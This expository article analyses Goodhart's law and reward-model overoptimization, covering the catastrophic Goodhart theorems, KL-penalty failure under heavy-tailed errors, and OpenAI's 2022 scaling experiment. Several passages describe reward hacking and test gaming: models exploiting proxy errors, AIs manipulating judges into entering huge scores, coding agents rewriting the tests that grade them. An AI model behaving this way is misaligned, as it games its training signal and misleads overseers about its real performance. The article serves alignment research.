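Mind also suggests that if V has an upper limit and the noise doesn't, the options that look most promising will be the ones with the most noise. That is true, but those options may still have high V. Suppose V is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, and the noise is standard normal. Out of a million options, the highest U is then about 5.4, of which about 4.6 is noise and 0.8 is V, close to V's maximum. Whether selecting for high U also yields high V depends on the shape of the noise as well as its size, and later theorems on error distributions make this precise.

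All four types begin with a proxy that tracks V in ordinary cases. *Against Proxy Optimization*, a philosophy article by Neth forthcoming as of 2026, distinguishes correlated proxies from "subset" proxies, which count only some of the things that matter. For example, a university department that maximizes its number of publications gives no weight to their originality. Neth asks when maximizing a proxy leads to bad outcomes, a question that Yudkowsky left open in 2017 and that researchers are still studying.

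### The line of citation

Manheim and Garrabrant do not cite the Arbital page. Their seven references include Garrabrant's taxonomy but nothing by Yudkowsky, and they write "Goodhart effects" where Garrabrant's earlier post had "Goodhart's curse". The paper therefore gives readers no direct way to find the argument that prompted the classification.

Other documents still make the connection easy to establish. Yudkowsky credits Garrabrant with the normal case, Garrabrant quotes Yudkowsky's definition in describing the three levels, and the paper builds on the taxonomy that replaced those levels. Garrabrant's announcement for MIRI ends by recommending Yudkowsky's page. Yudkowsky's credit to Garrabrant has also been garbled in the LessWrong copy of *Goodhart's Curse*, which prints "111" where Garrabrant's name used to be.

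Manheim and Garrabrant also change the claim. Yudkowsky predicts the direction of the error, with U exceeding V. They define a Goodhart effect as a collapse in the statistical relationship between the proxy and the goal, caused by optimization. This definition is closer to Charles Goodhart's wording, but it makes one of their own four types hard to justify.

### Whether regressional failure is Goodhart's law

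A LessWrong post, *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, objects that regressional failure isn't an example of Goodhart's law. According to the law, a measure stops being good when it becomes a target. If taller people are better at basketball on average, even among the very tallest, then height was an imperfect measure before anyone selected on it and is no worse afterwards. People who choose players by height will miss the best player, but only because they could never measure ability exactly.

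The post concedes, as a technicality, that the correlation between two quantities is usually lower within the top of the range. In the normal case, the correlation between U and V is 0.71 across all options but only about 0.30 among the top 1% by U. This matters little, because an extra point of U still brings half a point of V on average, as it does elsewhere. The correlation falls because the top options have similar U scores, so a larger share of the differences in V among them comes from things that U doesn't capture.

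The post therefore proposes limiting Goodhart's law to failures that go beyond the unavoidable loss from having an imperfect measure. It allows one possible exception, for cases where people expect two highly correlated quantities to peak together and are surprised when they don't.

Manheim replied by pointing to the paper, which says more about this last effect. He and Garrabrant call regressional failure the most fundamental type, because every inexact measure must diverge from its goal at the extremes. But they acknowledge in a footnote that their categories do not match what Goodhart and others originally discussed, so the objection is right about the history. The relationship in the normal case doesn't collapse, so it doesn't meet the paper's own definition either.

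Removing regressional failure from Goodhart's law would not remove it from Goodhart's curse, which Yudkowsky built partly from the optimizer's curse, but it would clarify how much each part contributes. Regression by itself means that U is too high. For V to be low, there must also be another condition, such as noisier estimates for worse options, a boundary like the edge of Garrabrant's circle, or a way of raising U that bypasses V. OpenAI researchers later used the regressional and extremal types to interpret their measurements of a language model under strong optimization.

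Regressional failure is also the type for which Smith and Winkler's Bayesian correction seems best suited. The researcher Abram Demski once claimed that the correction defeats it, but in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* he withdraws the claim and writes that Bayesian reasoning does not fully defeat even this type.

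## How the tail of the error decides the outcome

Yudkowsky left open the exact conditions under which the curse applies. In *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (2023), AI safety researchers Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa quote his admission and try to supply part of the answer. They study regressional failure, where U = V + X and the error X is independent of V, so a good option is no more likely than a bad one to be overestimated. Garrabrant's normal case has this form, and in it V keeps rising as the search continues. Thomas and Kwa found that this result depends on how quickly the probability of an error falls as its size increases.

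A distribution is light-tailed if the probability of exceeding x eventually falls at least as fast as an exponential curve, and heavy-tailed if it falls more slowly than any exponential. Human height is close to normal, which is light-tailed, so nobody is ten times taller than average. Wealth roughly follows a power law, which is heavy-tailed, and some people are many thousands of times richer than average.

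### Two theorems about a cutoff

Thomas and Kwa model optimization as a cutoff. They discard every option with U below a threshold t, average V over the remaining options, and raise t without limit.

Their first theorem concerns heavy-tailed errors. It requires V to have a finite average and X to be "subexponential", a slightly stronger property than heavy-tailed. (When two independent subexponential errors have a very large sum, nearly all of it almost always comes from one of them.) V must also have a lighter tail than X by more than a linear factor, meaning that for some p above 1,

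tᵖ × Pr(V > t) / Pr(X > t) → 0.

Under these conditions, the average V of the surviving options tends to the average V of all options, so selecting on U gains nothing in the limit. Thomas and Kwa call this "catastrophic Goodhart". If V's tail were only slightly lighter than the error's, a few survivors would score highly because their V was enormous, and they would keep the average up.

The theorem for light-tailed errors requires that Pr(X > t + 1) / Pr(X > t) tends to zero, which holds for normal errors and errors with a maximum size. If V also has a finite average and no upper limit, the average V of the survivors grows without limit. Thomas and Kwa published both proofs in a follow-up post, *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* (2023).

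To see where the difference comes from, suppose the cutoff is 30. An option with a V of 0 needs an error of at least 30 to pass the cutoff, while an option with a V of 1 needs only 29. The better option's advantage is the probability of an error of at least 29 divided by the probability of an error of at least 30.

| Distribution of the error | Advantage of one extra unit of V at a cutoff of 30 | At a cutoff of 300 |
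|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | about 7 trillion times | about 10¹³⁰ times |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 2.7 times | 2.7 times |
| Power law, Pr(X > x) = 1/x³ | 1.11 times | 1.01 times |

Raising the cutoff favors good options more and more strongly when errors are normally distributed, but with power-law errors this advantage shrinks toward zero. An option that needs an error of 301 to pass the cutoff is then almost as likely to pass as one that needs 300. The options that pass are therefore a nearly random sample of all the options, apart from their errors.

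Exponential errors fall between the cases the two theorems cover. Each extra unit of V multiplies an option's chance of surviving by about 2.7 regardless of the cutoff, so stricter selection helps only up to a point. If V is standard normal, its average among the survivors levels off at 1 as the cutoff rises.

V may also be heavy-tailed. Thomas and Kwa give an example in which V and X both have a probability density proportional to exp(−√|x|). A total of 100 is then about 60 times as likely to come from 100 of one and none of the other as from 50 of each. With normal distributions, an even split is by far the most likely. So when both are heavy-tailed, a very high score is nearly all value or nearly all error, and a modest difference between the tails determines which. If V's tail is heavier by a wide enough margin, the theorem applies with V and X exchanged, and selection on U raises V without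 raising the average error.

### A rare error in a long list

The theorems describe behavior in a limit, and behavior before that limit can differ. Suppose one option in a million has an error of +100, the others have no error, and V is standard normal. An agent picks the option with the highest U.

| Number of options | Average V of the chosen option |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.0 |
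| 3,000,000 | 1.0 |
| 10,000,000 | 1.5 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 3.2 |
| 10,000,000,000 | 3.9 |

In a list of 10,000 options, there is a 99% chance that none is faulty, and the agent then gets the best V on the list, about 3.9 on average. A list of ten million contains about ten faulty options. The agent always takes one of these, so it gets the best V among those ten, about 1.5, although the list probably contains an option with a V above 5.

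V recovers under a still wider search because this error has a ceiling. Once the agent is choosing only among faulty options, all of them have the same +100 error, so it picks the one with the highest V. An error with a ceiling is light-tailed, so V eventually rises without limit, as the light-tail theorem implies. But the agent needs about ten billion options to get back to the V it had with ten thousand. If the faulty options had heavy-tailed errors instead of a fixed one, a wider search would keep finding larger errors, and V would not recover.

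The agent goes wrong once its list is long enough to contain a faulty option. In tests on lists of a few thousand options, the proxy would very probably look perfect.

### Why a KL penalty can fail

Developers who use RLHF usually subtract a KL penalty from the reward instead of applying a cutoff, hoping to keep the language model to outputs that the reward model scores accurately. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (NeurIPS 2024) that the penalty cannot do this if the errors are heavy-tailed. Unlike the 2023 post, the paper does not cite Yudkowsky's page.

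Their proof constructs a model that would defeat the penalty. Start with the original model and pick a very high score, t. Make outputs that score above t more frequent, so that together they occur with probability c/t, and leave everything else in its original proportions. Since each of these outputs scores more than t, the average reward rises by about c or more. The KL divergence is roughly

(c/t) × ln[(c/t) / Pr(U > t)],

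where Pr(U > t) is how often the original model scored above t.

Suppose that probability is 1/t³ and the aim is to raise the average reward by at least 100. If t is a million, the altered model gives an extreme output one time in 10,000, and the KL divergence is about 0.003. If t is a billion, it gives one only once in ten million, and the divergence falls to about 0.000005. For comparison, picking the better of two answers produces a divergence of about 0.19. If the original scores had an exponential tail, the same change to the model would produce a divergence of about 100 however large t was. With a heavy tail, the divergence shrinks as t grows because extreme scores are not rare enough for the logarithm to offset the shrinking c/t.

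A model can therefore have an arbitrarily high reward with an arbitrarily small penalty. If V is light-tailed, a small KL divergence also keeps V's average close to its starting value, so U goes to infinity while people get nothing more of what they want. This step doesn't assume that V and X are independent. If V is heavy-tailed too, a small KL divergence places almost no restriction on it. Kwa's post on the result, *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* (2024), says that V could even go to minus infinity.

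If X and V are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, the best model under a KL penalty achieves higher and higher V as developers relax the penalty.

Kwa and colleagues prove that bad models exist, but not that training finds them. They expect that in ordinary training the reward and the KL divergence would both grow, and that V might grow too. They are more worried about training that holds the KL divergence at a fixed target, as some developers do. In their informal model of this case, an AI can adjust the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it exploits an error and how extreme the exploited errors are. Once the reward is large, lowering quality reduces the reward less than exploiting errors less often does, so quality falls first.

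The altered model behaves almost exactly like the original, so the failure is hard to notice from its outputs. Kwa first wrote that detecting it could be impossible. A commenter replied that training has to encounter extreme rewards before it can reinforce the behavior that earns them, and that anyone looking for outliers would easily catch rewards that large. Kwa accepted the criticism and changed "impossible" to "difficult". The commenter's point is strong for current methods, where developers can log every score. Kwa remains concerned about future training methods that might reinforce behavior without leaving a visible record of extreme rewards.

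### The tails of real reward models

Nobody can measure a reward model's error X directly, because that would require knowing the true utility V, so Kwa and colleagues examined the distribution of the proxy reward U, which is the sum of X and V. If U is light-tailed, X very probably is too, unless X and V both have heavy tails that happen to cancel.

"Catastrophic Goodhart" tested two reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B-alpha. Both scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Starling also scored 16,000 shorter texts written by the chatbot Llama 7B-chat. Pythia's scores for random text and Starling's scores for Llama's text were both roughly normal. Starling's scores for random text were harder to classify, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. Llama's texts are the better guide to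 RLHF because developers start it from a working language model.

Random sampling rarely reaches the extremes, so the researchers also ran an automated search for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best sequence scored only about 2.2, and Llama would almost never write it (the natural logarithm of its probability was about −1,340). A model that produced this sequence 1% of the time and otherwise behaved like Llama would have a KL divergence of 13.35, but its average reward would be less than 0.03 higher than Llama's. With the same KL divergence, a model could instead give only the highest-scoring one in 600,000 of Llama's answers. The search therefore found no way to get an enormous score at a low KL divergence. But it covered only a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, and a better search might find a way.

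Strictly speaking, no such reward model can be heavy-tailed, because it accepts a finite number of inputs and so has a highest score. Kwa and colleagues count a distribution as heavy-tailed in practice if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed curve fits it well over that range. The faulty options with an error of +100 show why this is sensible, since an upper limit helps little if the search never gets far enough for V to recover.

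More recent evidence also suggests that ordinary reward models have light tails. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, describe widely used open models as approximately light-tailed on familiar prompts, so they had to create heavy tails artificially. They raised the size of a small reward model's scores to the 6th, 8th or 10th power, keeping each score's sign, and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on the results. A stronger reward model, not used in training, stood in for V. Under a KL penalty, the small reward model's reward generally kept rising while the stronger model's score rose and then collapsed. Limits based on Rényi divergence, which penalizes large increases in an output's probability more heavily than KL divergence does, worked better.

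Raising scores to a power in this way doesn't change the order of the answers, so best-of-n sampling would choose the same ones before and after. The collapse therefore comes from how training responds to the size of the scores, as the KL theorem would suggest. Giving the reward an upper and lower bound, one of the remedies in Kwa's post, closes the loophole in the KL penalty. But if the bounded scores stay in the same order, a best-of-n search or a cutoff that keeps the same share of options will produce the same V as before. Kwa and colleagues add that bounds can also create errors, because a bounded reward gives a stock-trading AI no incentive to pursue very large gains or avoid very large losses.

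In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) use "heavy" and "light" differently from Kwa and colleagues. Their scores run from 0 to 1, and they call a tail heavy when many answers score close to 1. They sampled 1,024 answers to each of 500 prompts and found tails that ranged from light to heavy, depending on the prompt. They argue that a selection rule should be more cautious on the heavy-tailed prompts, which may be good advice, but their finding is compatible with real tails being light in Kwa and colleagues' sense.

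Kwa's post gives several reasons to think future rewards could instead be heavy-tailed. AIs that exploit bugs in physics simulators sometimes get values thousands of times larger than normal. An AI scored by a person or another model on an open-ended scale might manipulate the judge into entering an enormous number. An AI trained to maximize its expected wealth might do best by trying to hack its own bank balance, even with a tiny chance of success. These mechanisms are plausible, but the measurements so far come from reward models that score text.

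### Weak, strong and benign Goodhart

El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi and Lê-Nguyên Hoang reached a similar result in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) by asking whether U and V stay correlated among the top options. They call Goodhart's law weak if the correlation falls to zero, so that further optimization is useless, and strong if it becomes negative, so that further optimization does harm. They assume that V and X are independent in all but one of their theorems.

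When V is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential, the result is weak, meaning that V improves at first and then levels off. With an average error of 0.1, for instance, V starts at 0.5 before selection and settles at about 0.90. When the error follows a power law, the result is strong, meaning that V rises, peaks and then falls back to 0.5.

The negative correlation arises because a power-law error that clears a threshold exceeds it, on average, by an amount proportional to the threshold. If the error's density falls as 1/x³·⁵ and the cutoff is 10, an option with a V of 0 needs an error of at least 10 to pass, and its average score when it passes is 16.7. An option with a V of 1 needs an error of at least 9, and its average score when it passes is 16.0. So among the options that pass the cutoff, the worse ones tend to have higher scores.

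El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rule of thumb for how selective one can safely be. If the correlation between U and V is 0.9, selecting more narrowly than the top 49% can be counterproductive. At a correlation of 0.99, the threshold is the top 14%. The rule comes from cases where V has an upper limit and shouldn't be taken as general. In their own example where V and X both follow power laws, the rule would put the start of harm at about one option in 256, but harm begins only at about one in four million.

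In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025), the definitions depend mainly on what happens to V.

| Outcome | Correlation between U and V among the top options | V as optimization continues |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | Stays positive | Rises to its maximum |
| Benign | Falls to zero | Rises to its maximum |
| Weak | Not part of the definition | Stays below some level short of its maximum |
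| Strong | Not part of the definition | Falls to its minimum |

Under these definitions, Garrabrant's normal case is benign, and the case where V peaks and then falls back to 0.5 changes from strong to weak because 0.5 is not the minimum. A "strong" result in the earlier paper may therefore mean only that selection eventually gains nothing.

### When the error depends on the value

If V and X are independent, selecting on U can't lower the average V. For any given error x, the cutoff t keeps the options whose V is at least t − x, and removing the lowest values can't lower an average. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* includes this result as an exercise, and a second exercise shows that the guarantee disappears without independence. The solution uses a proxy that is unbiased at every V, with errors that are equally likely to be upward or downward and grow very quickly as V gets worse. The highest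 scores then belong to terrible options with upward errors, so the average V of the selected options goes to minus infinity as t rises.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove the same thing under tighter restrictions in their one theorem that does not assume independence. In their example, the error averages zero and has the same variance at every V, but its tail is heavier where V is lower. This difference in the tails is enough to send V to minus infinity. Checking the proxy's bias and variance separately for good and bad options would not reveal the problem.

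Majka and El-Mhamdi analyze two kinds of dependence. In the first, V and X are jointly normal and may be correlated. If V varies more than X, V still rises without limit as U rises. If X varies more than V and the two are negatively correlated, V can fall as U rises. This happens only if U was negatively correlated with V from the start, and nobody would have chosen such a proxy.

In their second example, options with a low V tend to have a large error. V has an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, and the error across all options follows a power law with a minimum of 1. If the error's density falls as 1/x³, options that score above 100 have an average V of about 0.0001, so selection has removed almost all the value. A lighter tail makes the loss worse. If the density falls as 1/x⁴, the average V is about 0.000001, because a large error is then even stronger evidence of a low V. In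 both versions, the error is light-tailed at any fixed V and heavy-tailed only when options with different values are pooled.

Kwa and colleagues found light-tailed errors in the open reward models they tested. Under their theory, light-tailed errors that are independent of true value should make overoptimization impossible, yet OpenAI researchers had observed it in 2022. Their best explanation is that the errors are not independent, and they suggest that the outputs with the largest errors also have features that people dislike. Two other possibilities are that OpenAI's reward models had heavy-tailed errors and that a better search would find heavy tails in the open models too.

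Independence cannot be replaced with the weaker requirement that the error be light-tailed at every value of V, which a comment on the 2023 post suggested. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in a footnote. V is standard normal. If V lies between −1 and 1, the error is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, and otherwise there is no error. The proxy is unbiased everywhere and exact for the best options. To score 20, an option outside the noisy band must have a V of 20, which is far less likely than an option inside the band having an error ten standard deviations above average. Nearly all options that pass a high cutoff therefore come from the noisy band, where V cannot exceed 1.

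Kwa and colleagues say that V tends to 0 in this example, but the limit is 1. An option at the top of the band needs an error of only 19 to reach 20, and an error above 19 is more than 100 times as likely as one above 20, so the options that reach 20 are concentrated near the top of the band. Their main point still holds, since V stops at 1 instead of growing without limit. If the noisy band ran from −2 to −1 instead, V would tend to −1, which is worse than choosing at random.

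If the errors in this example had a standard deviation of 2 at every V, V would rise without limit. Removing the errors from the best options prevents this, because those options then lack the upward errors they need to match the scores of overestimated mediocre ones. So when error is independent of V, as the light-tail theorem assumes, optimization succeeds partly because the proxy overestimates excellent options as often as mediocre ones.

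A simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang shows how dependence could arise without anyone designing it. They scored 100,000 versions of a recommendation algorithm by how well each would satisfy a user. The proxy underestimated how far the user's tastes would drift toward what the algorithm had already shown them. U and V had a correlation of 0.8 across all versions, but the version with the highest U (61,099) had a V of only 986. The highest V was 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang acknowledge that the model is a toy, but its error comes from a single wrong assumption about the user rather than from random noise.

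### Is independence a reasonable assumption?

Thomas and Kwa apply their theorems to a plan for getting alignment research from an untrusted AI. The AI generates proposals, human judges rate them, and people keep the highest-rated ones. V is a proposal's true quality and X is the judges' error. If V is light-tailed, the plan requires X to be light-tailed too. If V is heavy-tailed, X must not be much heavier-tailed than V.

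Readers objected that the judges' errors would not be independent of quality. Judges who assess ordinary proposals well may fail completely when a proposal contains superhumanly clever manipulation, and there is no reason for that failure to behave like random noise. The smile maximizer's proxy fails in a similar way.

Thomas and Kwa had already called independence a very strong assumption that real cases violate. For example, ambitious proposals probably vary more in quality and are also harder to judge. Dependence can also help, since some excellent work, such as a formal proof, is easy to check. In reply to critics, they defended independence as a toy model. Some features, like a solution to a real problem, raise a proposal's rating by making it better. Others, like sophisticated vocabulary and an optimistic tone, raise the rating without improving the proposal. If the two kinds of features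 vary independently, so do V and X.

One critic asked whether the argument was circular, with the authors assuming independence because it produced the result they wanted. They admitted choosing it because more realistic assumptions would have made an already difficult proof harder. They also argued that whatever produces an extreme error, such as a trick that makes a judge type a huge number, probably has little effect on V either way. This defense is reasonable for accidental glitches but much weaker for a capable AI that changes the world to raise its score, because those changes could easily affect what people value.

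A year later, Kwa was less willing to defend the independence assumption, calling it "pretty unrealistic" in the comments on *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* and saying there is no obvious way to weaken it. He expected real errors to be heavier-tailed than V, partly because Goodhart's law is common in practice and partly because AIs that exploit their rewards often reach very high reward. The result would then depend on how good the outcomes with enormous errors are, and he doubted they would be good. A commenter concluded that without independence the theory predicts almost nothing. That goes too far, since the KL result never needed independence, but knowing the error's tail is not enough to predict V.

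### What "catastrophic" means

Another reader objected to the word "catastrophic", which in these theorems means that V ends up no better than if nobody had optimized. An AI company could conclude from this that the worst case is harmless and continue without slowing down.

The authors replied that they had chosen the word to echo "catastrophic forgetting", the machine-learning term for a model completely losing one skill while learning another. They added that independence rules out outcomes worse than average. They could have obtained worse outcomes by assuming a particular dependence, but earlier work had already shown that optimizing one goal can damage another. They found it more interesting that optimization can fail even when the error is independent of V. They agreed that extremal failure is probably more important overall.

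Their last reply concerns the baseline. If RLHF leaves V unchanged, the model is no better aligned than before training, which is a bad result for a company that was trying to improve it. For a superintelligent system, they suggest that the right baseline might be a random and irreversible change to the world, and that doing only as well as the average such change would be a disaster.

The reader is right about current language models, whose untrained outputs are mostly harmless text. The paper's answer works for a very powerful system only if the system's typical actions would already be disastrous. That is a claim about its starting behavior, which a theorem about tails cannot establish. In Yudkowsky's example, the badly understood actions are worse than the others, so V and X are dependent and the problem does not arise.

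## OpenAI's 2022 experiment on reward-model overoptimization

In theory, V can keep rising, level off or fall as people select harder on U, depending on how the errors behave. It takes an experiment to find out which happens with a real reward model, and the OpenAI researchers Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurement in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Before then, developers had often seen a language model's answers get worse while its reward kept rising, but nobody had measured the effect in detail because that would take a very large number of human judgments.

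### A reward model in place of people

Gao and colleagues avoided the cost by replacing the human judges with a reward model. This "gold" reward model has 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. It came from OpenAI's earlier work on InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. The gold model's score, called the gold reward, counts as V by definition.

A language model generated pairs of answers to the same prompts, and the gold model labeled the answer it scored higher as preferred. The researchers collected 100,000 of these comparisons, held back 10% for testing and trained proxy reward models on the rest. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, all smaller than the gold model.

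The researchers then optimized a language model against each proxy, using best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and recorded both scores during optimization. They set the language model's average score before optimization to 0 and measured gold reward in standard deviations. Neither method selects for or against gold reward, so both are neutral optimizers in Yudkowsky's sense.

### The two curves

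Proxy reward kept rising under both methods, while gold reward rose, peaked and then fell. Two short formulas fit the gold curves well. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, then

best-of-n: gold reward = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(α − β ln d).

The coefficients α and β differ by method and proxy. Roughly, α describes the early gain and β describes how strongly the curve bends down.

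The best-of-n formula is a parabola, αd − βd², with slope α − 2βd. The slope reaches zero at d = α/(2β), so that is where gold reward peaks, at a height of α²/(4β). Gold reward is back to 0 at d = α/β, twice as far out. (A caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum score, but it is the position of the peak.)

The paper shows its coefficients only in charts, so the following example uses round numbers, α = 1 and β = 0.25. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

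| Samples, n | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 0 |

With these numbers, taking about 147 samples is best. A developer who took 1,000 would lose only 0.05 and might never notice. Erasing the whole gain would take 24 million samples, because d grows roughly with the square root of ln n.

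Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, and the formula predicted the new results accurately, although this sixtyfold increase in n raises d by only about 30%. The reinforcement-learning formula had an easier test, because the researchers chose its form after seeing all the data. They then fitted its coefficients to the early part of each curve and checked them against the rest.

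In the reinforcement-learning formula, gold reward peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to 0 at d = e^(α/β), about 2.7 times as far out. The formula also implies an infinitely steep rise at d = 0, which can't be right. The researchers acknowledge that it probably fails there, but the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated less well.

Reinforcement learning uses much more KL divergence than best-of-n to produce the same improvement or the same overoptimization. The researchers therefore warn against using KL divergence to compare how hard different methods optimize. The methods look more alike when gold reward is plotted against proxy reward, although reinforcement learning starts with a larger gap between the two scores and reaches a higher peak gold reward.

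### Proxy size, data and the KL penalty

Larger proxies were less prone to overoptimization. For both methods, β fell smoothly and roughly logarithmically as the number of parameters increased. For reinforcement learning, α hardly changed, so a larger proxy mainly delayed the peak.

More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Training a proxy on four times as many different comparisons raised gold reward substantially, but training it on the same comparisons four times made no difference. Gao and colleagues suspected that two proxies with equal accuracy on held-out comparisons would withstand optimization equally well, whatever their sizes, but found only weak evidence for this.

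The researchers also compared language models of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, using the same proxy. The larger model started with better answers and gained less from optimization. They had expected it to overoptimize sooner, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both models. The gap between proxy and gold reward was also almost the same, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

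With the KL penalty, training settled closer to the starting model, but gold reward at any given KL divergence was the same as without the penalty. Developers could have got the same gold reward by using a run without the penalty and stopping it early. Proxy reward was higher with the penalty, so the gap between the two scores was wider.

This finding is less secure than the others. Gao, commenting as leogao on a forum summary of the paper, said that it had not appeared in some other training settings, though it had recurred in other environments. The training algorithm also limits how far the model can move in each step, which may already have some of the same effect as the penalty.

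### Why simple noise cannot explain the fall

Gao and colleagues tested whether regressional failure with independent, normal errors, as in Garrabrant's normal case, could alone explain their curves. If it could, gold reward would have kept rising with proxy reward, but it eventually fell. So either the errors are not independent and normal, or regressional failure is not the only problem.

Their proof covers normal errors and errors confined to a very narrow range, but the argument applies more widely. If X is independent of V and the logarithm of its density is concave, as it is for normal, uniform and exponential errors, the average V never falls as U rises, whatever the distribution of V. The remaining explanations are independent errors that don't meet the concavity condition, such as heavy-tailed ones, and errors that depend on V. Kwa and colleagues' measurements make heavy tails look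 less likely.

In the 2022 paper, the researchers attribute the fall mainly to extremal failure. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. On this reading, β measures extremal failure, and the difference between the slope of the proxy curve and α reflects regressional failure.

The more cautious published version (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023) keeps the argument about noise but omits the passage that identifies extremal failure as a cause. A commenter on the forum summary had doubted that the effects of different types of Goodhart failure could be separated so neatly. leogao replied that some regressional failure can be separated cleanly, but agreed that the rest is "a bit blurry".

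In the theoretical paper *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) study questions whose answers are either right or wrong. They show that best-of-n results can improve and then get worse as n grows, even if the scores of right and wrong answers are each normally distributed. This happens when right answers score higher on average but the scores of wrong answers vary more.

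For example, suppose half of a model's answers are right. Their scores average 1, with a standard deviation of 1, and the wrong answers' scores average 0, with a standard deviation of 1.5.

| Samples, n | Chance that the chosen answer is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 65% |
| 10 | 63% |
| 100 | 45% |
| 1,000 | 21% |
| 10,000 | 6% |

An answer that scores 2 has a 69% chance of being right, but an answer that scores 5 has only a 12% chance. Right answers score higher on average, but wrong answers' scores vary more, so wrong answers reach extreme scores like 5 far more often. The highest-scoring answer is therefore likely to be right when it is picked from a few samples, but wrong when it is picked from many.

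Yano and colleagues also give a rough formula for the turning point, exp((μ₁ − μ₂)² / (2(σ₁ − σ₂)²)), where μ₁ and μ₂ are the two averages and σ₁ and σ₂ are the two standard deviations. In this example it gives about 7 samples, close to the true peak at 5. With other averages and standard deviations, accuracy can instead rise throughout, fall throughout, or fall and then rise.

This is consistent with the argument of Gao and colleagues, which requires the noise to be independent of V, but it shows that their curve could appear even if the search never left the kind of answers the proxy was trained on. Yudkowsky's ten-action example works the same way, since its bad actions are the ones with noisy estimates. A rise and fall in gold reward is therefore good evidence that the errors are not simple independent noise, but it doesn't show which other kind they are.

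### What the experiment adds to the Arbital argument

Gao and colleagues found that V itself fell in a working system, even though the optimizer was not designed to lower it. Yudkowsky had worried about such a fall, and Smith and Winkler's theorem does not settle whether it happens. The gap between the scores also widened as the search continued, as Yudkowsky had predicted.

But the experiment supports only a milder version of his claim. Optimization improved the answers at first, and a developer who stopped near the peak would have kept most or all of the gain. The larger of the two language models tested also exploited the proxy no more than the smaller one did.

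The experiment also does not test Yudkowsky's claim that even an unbiased estimate would lead to trouble, because a trained reward model may be biased from the start and the researchers did not try to make theirs unbiased. The results best fit the fourth step of his argument, in which the search ends up where the AI learned V badly. But his argument gives no formula for when the decline begins, and the researchers found their formulas by fitting curves, not by deriving them.

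Gao and colleagues tested a version of Yudkowsky's claim without attributing it to him or citing the Arbital page. They interpret their results using Manheim and Garrabrant's types of Goodhart's law. Yudkowsky appears in their references only as a co-author of a paper on corrigibility, the question of whether an AI will let people correct it.

### The limits of a gold model

The gold model is itself a proxy for what people want. One riddle in the experiment was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 samples was "A sponge", with a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado, with a proxy reward of 0.90 but a gold reward of −0.34. The experiment was designed to measure this kind of failure. The best of 30,000 described a pothole as "a structural vulnerability" that lets water in. Its gold reward was 0.55, higher than the sponge's,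 although most people would prefer the sponge.

The published version therefore says the method can give only a lower bound on overoptimization. If the proxy and the gold model both overrate confident-sounding text, optimization will produce more of it and both scores will rise, even if human readers get worse answers. The researchers expect the underestimate to grow as the proxy approaches the gold model's size.

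In the forum discussion, Leo Gao distinguishes three gaps between a reward model and what people want. The reward model may fail on unfamiliar answers, it may not fit its training data perfectly, and the data may not reflect what people intended. The experiment covers the first two. The third arises when judges reward something that only looks good, as when a robot hand trained on human feedback learned to look as if it were grasping a ball. Gao thinks this gap plausibly accounts for most of the difficulty of giving an AI the right goal.

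The language models were also too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and the paper warns that its formulas may break down for language models that can. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), includes later failures that the 2022 set-up could not have produced, such as coding agents that rewrite the tests used to grade them.

### Later experiments with checkable answers

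Experiments can avoid the gold model's limits by using tasks where a computer can check the answer. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy and Karmakar, 2026) used short programs. V was the share of test cases that a program passed, and U was a simple model's prediction based only on the program's text.

In a small world of about 46,000 possible programs, V began at 0.08, peaked at around 512 samples and fell to 0.10 at 2,048. Choosing by running the programs gave 0.83. The curve has the same shape as the 2022 one, although V never fell below its starting level. An independent error with a heavy tail could also have produced that result, so this experiment does not establish the cause either.

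Reddy and Karmakar then wrote down their predictions before trying a world of about ten billion programs. They expected the simple model to fail again, but V levelled off, at 0.19 with 256 samples and 0.18 with 4,096. With a more accurate learned model as the proxy, V reached 0.36 at 4,096 samples and was still rising. Whether it would eventually have fallen is unknown.

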